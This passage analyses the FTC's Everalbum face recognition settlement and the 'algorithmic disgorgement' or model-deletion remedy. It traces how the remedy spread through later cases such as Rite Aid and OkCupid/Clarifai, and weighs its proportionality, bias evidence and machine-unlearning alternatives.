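Chopra argued that Everalbum "took greater care" with people in Illinois, Texas and Washington because those states had laws on biometric data. The places Everalbum chose for this extra care make his explanation hard to doubt. Users in Illinois could turn off face recognition eleven months before users in Ohio could, and Everalbum left the Illinois users' photos out of the June 2018 dataset.

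But the state laws did not stop Everalbum at first. Illinois had passed its law in 2008 and Texas in 2009, and Everalbum still switched face recognition on for users in both states in February 2017. It changed this in May 2018, the month the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. The European law may well have prompted the change, and the company may then have extended it to the American states where it also faced a legal risk.

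Chopra concluded from the case that Congress should not broadly preempt, or override, state law, because doing so would remove protections that had worked when the FTC could not threaten a penalty. Businesses that favour preemption say that a single national standard is easier to follow than dozens of different ones. Everalbum applied different rules by checking users' internet addresses, so the burden was bearable in its case. The result was still arbitrary, since a person's protection depended on where they lived. That is a good argument for a national minimum, but Congress could set one without stopping states from going further.

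Congress has not passed the broad preemption of state privacy laws that Chopra feared. There is still no general federal privacy law, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Deletion Rights Must Be a Priority in Privacy Legislation* describes a "patchwork of state laws" that differ in scope and enforcement. Much of the debate over preemption has moved to AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws.

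### Was face recognition too biased to use?

Chopra began his statement by calling the face recognition of the time "fundamentally flawed" and saying that it reinforced harmful biases. He supported moratoria or other severe restrictions on its use.

There was serious evidence of bias. A month later, Slaughter (2021) pointed out in *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security* that the technology was less accurate for people who were not white, and that police had wrongfully arrested Black men at least three times after faulty matches. One of the studies she cited, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is only indirect evidence because it tested software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. A 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the laboratory to which Everalbum had sent its technology, is more direct evidence.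 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one Asian or African American person for another than to mistake one white person for another.

Such gaps matter even when errors are rare. Suppose a system wrongly matches one in a million pairs of white faces. If police compare a suspect's photo with 10 million pictures, they can expect about ten false matches. At ten times that error rate, they can expect about 100, and each person wrongly matched could become a suspect.

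The same NIST study found that some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps, so "fundamentally flawed" was too sweeping even then. NIST's later evaluations have recorded large improvements in accuracy, but false matches remain more common for some groups, and the differences vary greatly between developers. This evidence supports testing each system before use more than banning them all. A moratorium could still make sense because the technology can identify strangers without their knowledge, a concern Slaughter also raised. That danger grows as the technology becomes more accurate.

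Chopra also asked the FTC to pursue companies that made false claims about the accuracy of face recognition or used it in discriminatory ways, and it later did. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using the technology unfairly to spot suspected shoplifters, and Rite Aid agreed not to use it for five years. In 2024 the FTC charged IntelliVision, a software developer, with falsely claiming that its product had no racial or gender bias.

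### Who called it "algorithmic disgorgement"?

Chopra did not use the phrase "algorithmic disgorgement", or even the word "disgorgement", in his Everalbum statement. Slaughter did more than anyone to attach the phrase to the remedy. In her speech on February 10, 2021, she called Everalbum's deletion an "innovative disgorgement remedy". She said the FTC routinely took back money that customers had paid for deceptively marketed products, and should likewise take the algorithms that companies had built with misused data. Nine days later, the law firm Orrick used the full phrase as a heading in *FTC Chairwoman Slaughter Sets Sights on Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Oversight* (2021). Slaughter adopted it in her August article. Trade publications also spread the idea, including Digiday, whose *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explained it to readers in media and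 marketing.

In a 2025 Jotwell review of the scholarship on the remedy, law professor Margot Kaminski credits both Chopra and Slaughter with promoting it inside the FTC. She suggests they may have been building a replacement for powers the agency was losing. The timing makes this plausible, because two days after the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement, the Supreme Court heard arguments in *AMG*, the case that ended monetary relief under Section 13(b).

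The name doesn't quite fit that purpose, because disgorgement normally means paying back money. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, one of the scholars Kaminski reviewed, prefers "model deletion" because the remedy controls a company's future conduct rather than collecting its past profits. On his reading, the FTC may have kept this power after *AMG* because model deletion is not really disgorgement.

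## Does deleting a model take away what the company gained?

Deleting a model takes away only part of what the company gained. It ends the income from that model, but the company keeps the money it has earned, the customers it has won and the skills its engineers have learned. A company with a replacement ready may not lose any sales. Everalbum, which later took the name of its face recognition brand, Paravision, released a replacement eight months before the FTC's order became final.

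### What did Everalbum lose?

Paravision announced on July 31, 2020 that it would close the Ever app. In a notice about the closure, it explained that the app had become increasingly unprofitable in competition with large technology companies, while its face recognition business had "thrived". It promised to delete users' photos and stop training models on them. In September 2020 it released a new face recognition model that, by its own account, used no data from Ever users. Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption* quotes the company's response in January 2021 that the proposed order "mirrors the course we had already set". The deadline for deleting the old models was not until August 2021.

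By the time the company had to delete the old models, it had been offering a substitute for almost a year. This timing does not prove that the FTC had no influence, because the company may have built the new model partly because it expected an order.

In May 2022, Paravision gave the FTC the compliance report that the order required, sworn by its chief executive, Doug Aley. The company said it had confirmed all the required deletions on time. It said it had trained the technology it was then selling only on public datasets, pictures of employees who had agreed in writing, and images from suppliers outside the United States and Europe whose contracts required them to obtain consent. Paravision had changed its data sources but was still selling face recognition to businesses and governments.

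| What Everalbum may have gained from Ever photos | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Models trained on the photos | The company swore that it had deleted them |
| Revenue from selling those models | The company kept it, because the order required no payment |
| Customers | The company remained free to sell them the new model |
| A reputation for accuracy | The company was still citing high rankings in federal tests in 2022 |
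| Engineers' know-how | Deleting files could not remove it |

The compliance report is too brief to show how much any of this was worth. Paravision did not identify the deleted models or disclose its revenue or customers. The order required it to keep accounting records but to hand them over only if the FTC asked. Outsiders also cannot tell whether its engineers used an old model to help build the new one, for example to sort the faces in a public dataset. The new model would then have benefited from Ever photos without training on any. Nothing suggests that Paravision did this, but its one-sentence confirmation of the deletions does not rule it out.

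Paravision credits its success to its engineering rather than to the Ever photos. If that is right, the photos contributed little and the company lost little through deletion. Otherwise, it kept a lead that the photos had helped it build. Its high ranking with a model trained on other data is consistent with both explanations.

### How did the remedy spread?

The FTC put deletion clauses in at least seven more settlements between 2022 and 2024. The first involved WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which ran a weight-management app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the company had violated COPPA by collecting children's data without their parents' consent. WW had to delete models built with that data and pay a civil penalty. In the YouTube case, also brought under COPPA, the FTC had obtained only a penalty.

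In 2023, the FTC accused the camera company Ring of giving hundreds of employees and contractors access to videos from inside customers' homes. Ring had to delete recordings from before March 2018 and any models built with them.

The settlement with Rite Aid later that year went further. The pharmacy chain had to give up face recognition for five years and delete the photos it had collected for its system, along with any models built from them. It also had to tell outside companies that had received the photos to do the same. The FTC had accused Rite Aid of using face recognition carelessly, which led employees to wrongly confront customers, but not of collecting the photos illegally.

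Christina Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that the term now covers two remedies. One targets a model because of how a company obtained the training data, as in Everalbum. The other targets a model because its use causes harm, even if all the data was lawful, and works more like a product recall. Rite Aid falls between them. The FTC objected to how the company had used its system, but the deletion clause covered models built from the photos. Two vendors supplied the system, and the clause would have covered its underlying model only if somebody had trained that model on Rite Aid's photos.

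Regulators abroad have taken up the idea too. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether users would run out of funds. Alipay had built it with data on about 40 million customers of another payment service, KakaoPay, who had not properly consented to the transfer.

### Why might deletion work better than a fine?

Deletion is most useful against first-time offenders like Larkfield, the hypothetical photo company, because the FTC usually cannot fine them. It lets the agency avoid a dispute over the company's gains. The agency also does not have to put a dollar value on the harm to customers, as Jotwell notes in its review of the scholarship. A company loses more when it has to delete a more valuable model, so the remedy becomes harsher as the temptation to break the law grows. Deletion can also stop a continuing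 harm that a fine would not, such as a model revealing private information from its training data.

Deletion also gives companies a reason to keep track of their data. Suppose Larkfield trained two of its five models on the misused photos. With good records, it can delete those two and keep the rest. Without them, its chief executive cannot safely swear that the other three weren't trained on the photos, and the company may have to delete all five. The same risk should make Larkfield's engineers check where photos came from before training begins, when it is easy to leave some out.

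How much deletion deters a company depends heavily on timing. If Larkfield had to withdraw its model at once and needed eight months to build a lawful replacement, it would lose $2 million of its $3 million in annual sales. If it built the replacement during the FTC's investigation, it would lose no sales. It would pay only for the new training and for photos it should have obtained lawfully, and it would still have reached the market early.

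*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a remedy that could close this gap, a "head-start" injunction borrowed from trade secret law. It would bar a company from using a model for as long as lawful development would have taken. The proposal concerns copyright cases, but the FTC could seek something similar in a privacy settlement. Against a company like Everalbum, the ban would have to cover the replacement model too.

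### When does deletion go too far?

These orders usually cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data in question. Daniel Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and thinks it can be badly out of proportion to the offence.

Suppose Larkfield had misused only 10,000 of its ten million training photos, or 0.1 percent, and had lawful rights to the rest. If every photo contributed equally to the model's value, the misused ones would account for $3,000 of its $3 million in annual sales. Losing the model for eight months would cost $2 million in sales, more than 600 times as much. By comparison, the penalty Google paid in 2012, which Chopra used as a benchmark, was less than six times what Google gained from its violation.

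But photos rarely contribute equally. If those 10,000 were Larkfield's only pictures of elderly people, and the airport would not have bought a system that failed on elderly travellers, the whole contract would depend on them. Lee points out that removing Shakespeare's works from the training data of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, would barely change its value. Lee's other example is CoCounsel, a legal assistant built on GPT-4 and further trained on more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions were a tiny share of the total data but probably the source of much of the product's value.

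Wilf-Townsend would therefore have courts ask how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If little of it did, deletion could still be right, depending on how blameworthy the company was, how much hardship deletion would cause, and whether a milder remedy would work. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024), an early version of his argument, gives the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI as a case where deletion would probably be disproportionate.

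Margot Kaminski replies in the Jotwell review that this test could bring back the valuation disputes that deletion was supposed to avoid. She has a point, since Larkfield and the FTC would each hire experts again. A reasonable compromise would be to presume that the misused data mattered and let the company prove otherwise, because it has the records and can run the tests. That would spare a model trained on a trivial amount of misused data without rewarding a company for keeping poor records.

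Lee also argues that the deletion clause placed no burden on Rite Aid, because the company did not develop face recognition models. Nor did the clause address the company's own decisions, including where it used face recognition. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white residents were the largest group, but most of the stores with face recognition were not. Even a perfectly accurate system would therefore have subjected customers who were not white to more surveillance. The five-year ban and the rules on any future surveillance system were better suited to that problem.

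Deletion can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Many companies may build products on one large language model, and all their products would stop working properly if its developer had to delete it. A hiring tool that discriminates against women might share its model with a harmless program for summarising emails. This is a strong objection to deleting a widely used model immediately, but a court could give customers time to switch. The objection is weak in a case like Everalbum, where the company had already built a substitute.

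### Would a court order it?

The FTC has never had to defend a deletion order against a company that fought it. Cambridge Analytica did not answer the complaint, and the later companies settled.

Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives *AMG* as a remedy because it controls future conduct. A company could respond that destroying a model it made years ago is a remedy for past conduct, whatever the FTC calls it. Chopra's description of Everalbum's models as the "fruits of its deception" would support that argument. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that continued use of the model was still harming people or would make another violation more likely.

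Copyright owners have a clearer legal basis for seeking deletion, because federal law expressly allows courts to order the destruction of articles used to make infringing copies. A developer could still dispute whether its model is such an article. States have also sought deletion. In 2022, Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy any algorithm trained on biometric data that the company had captured unlawfully, but the settlement did not include deletion. In practice, deletion has mattered more as a threat in negotiations than as a court order.

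### Could a company remove the data's influence instead?

Researchers are trying to develop a less destructive option called machine unlearning. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) describes the aim as removing the traces of particular data from a finished model without training a new one from scratch, which is expensive for large models. One approach is to continue training the model, adjusting its weights so that it does worse on the unwanted data but still does well on the rest.

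Unlearning might make Larkfield's model worse at matching the customers whose photos the company had misused, which could protect their privacy. But the photos had also helped the model to recognise strangers, and some of that ability could survive even if the model no longer recognised the customers. Larkfield could therefore keep much of what it gained from the misuse.

It is also hard to check, because the obvious test is a comparison with a model trained from the start without the misused photos. If Larkfield has to build that model for the comparison, it might as well sell the new model and delete the old one.

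Companies could make removal easier by dividing their training data in advance. Larkfield could split its photos into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their results. It would then have to retrain only the models whose groups contained misused photos, which could be just one or all 20. Separate models may also be less accurate than one trained on everything. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* likewise suggests disabling only the affected parts of a model where its design allows this, or charging a continuing royalty where a ban would be disproportionate.

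In an August episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed unlearning alongside training-data attribution, the attempt to estimate how much particular data contributed to a model's behaviour. Reliable estimates would make Wilf-Townsend's test much easier to apply. If a company can afford to rebuild its model, as Everalbum did, retraining is still the cleaner solution. Unlearning is more attractive for a very large model with a little tainted data, but the company should have to pay for any benefit it keeps.

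### What happened with OkCupid and Clarifai?

The FTC could have required deletion again in 2026, in a case much like Everalbum, but its order did not. The case began in September 2014, when Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, asked one of the founders of the dating site OkCupid for data, writing in an email that OkCupid must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data". According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and the site gave it nearly three million user photos and demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no contract limiting how it could use the data.

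OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. When the New York Times was preparing a story about the photos in 2019, OkCupid denied having helped Clarifai and later told worried users the same thing. The FTC eventually went to court to make OkCupid's owner, Match, produce documents.

On March 30, 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and a Match subsidiary, which the commissioners had approved 2–0. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits the companies from misrepresenting how they handle OkCupid users' data and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It does not require them to pay anything or to delete photos or models. Clarifai was not a party, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. The order also does not require OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the photos, although Rite Aid had promised the FTC that it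 would make a similar request.

Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that this was the agency's first privacy case under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chair, and that the settlement lacked the compliance programme found in many earlier orders. Ferguson could not have imposed a fine for a first deception, but the missing deletion clause is harder to excuse because the agency had been obtaining such clauses for years.

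Clarifai deleted the data anyway. Reuters reported that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7. On April 16, Clarifai told the office of Democratic Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman dismissed the matter as a "completely baseless issue" invented by Democrats.

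Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It had received the photos more than eleven years earlier, so it may have had plenty of time to profit from them. Clarifai said it had not shared the data, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that models derived from the photos might still exist elsewhere. No order binds Clarifai, so the FTC could not seek penalties for violating one if the company had kept a copy.

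The case illustrates Lee's concern that the company that breaks its promise may not be the one that owns the model. A clause requiring OkCupid to delete its own models would have achieved little. But Clarifai had asked for the photos, and some of OkCupid's founders stood to gain from its success.

### Where does the FTC stand now?

Meador, one of the two commissioners who approved the settlement, made his remark about "more extreme measures" on the day the FTC announced the settlement. Hughes and Whitford took the remark as a sign that the agency might abandon the remedy. In 2021, Digiday reported that lawyers at Orrick had predicted the remedy was "here to stay". The settlement and Meador's remark make new deletion orders look less likely under the current leadership, but they are not a formal change of policy.

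In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered to a Senate committee on April 15, the FTC said the Supreme Court had decided *AMG* correctly but asked Congress to restore its power to make wrongdoers give up "the profits they earned by breaking the law". With that power, the FTC could have sought what Everalbum earned from its old models before deleting them.
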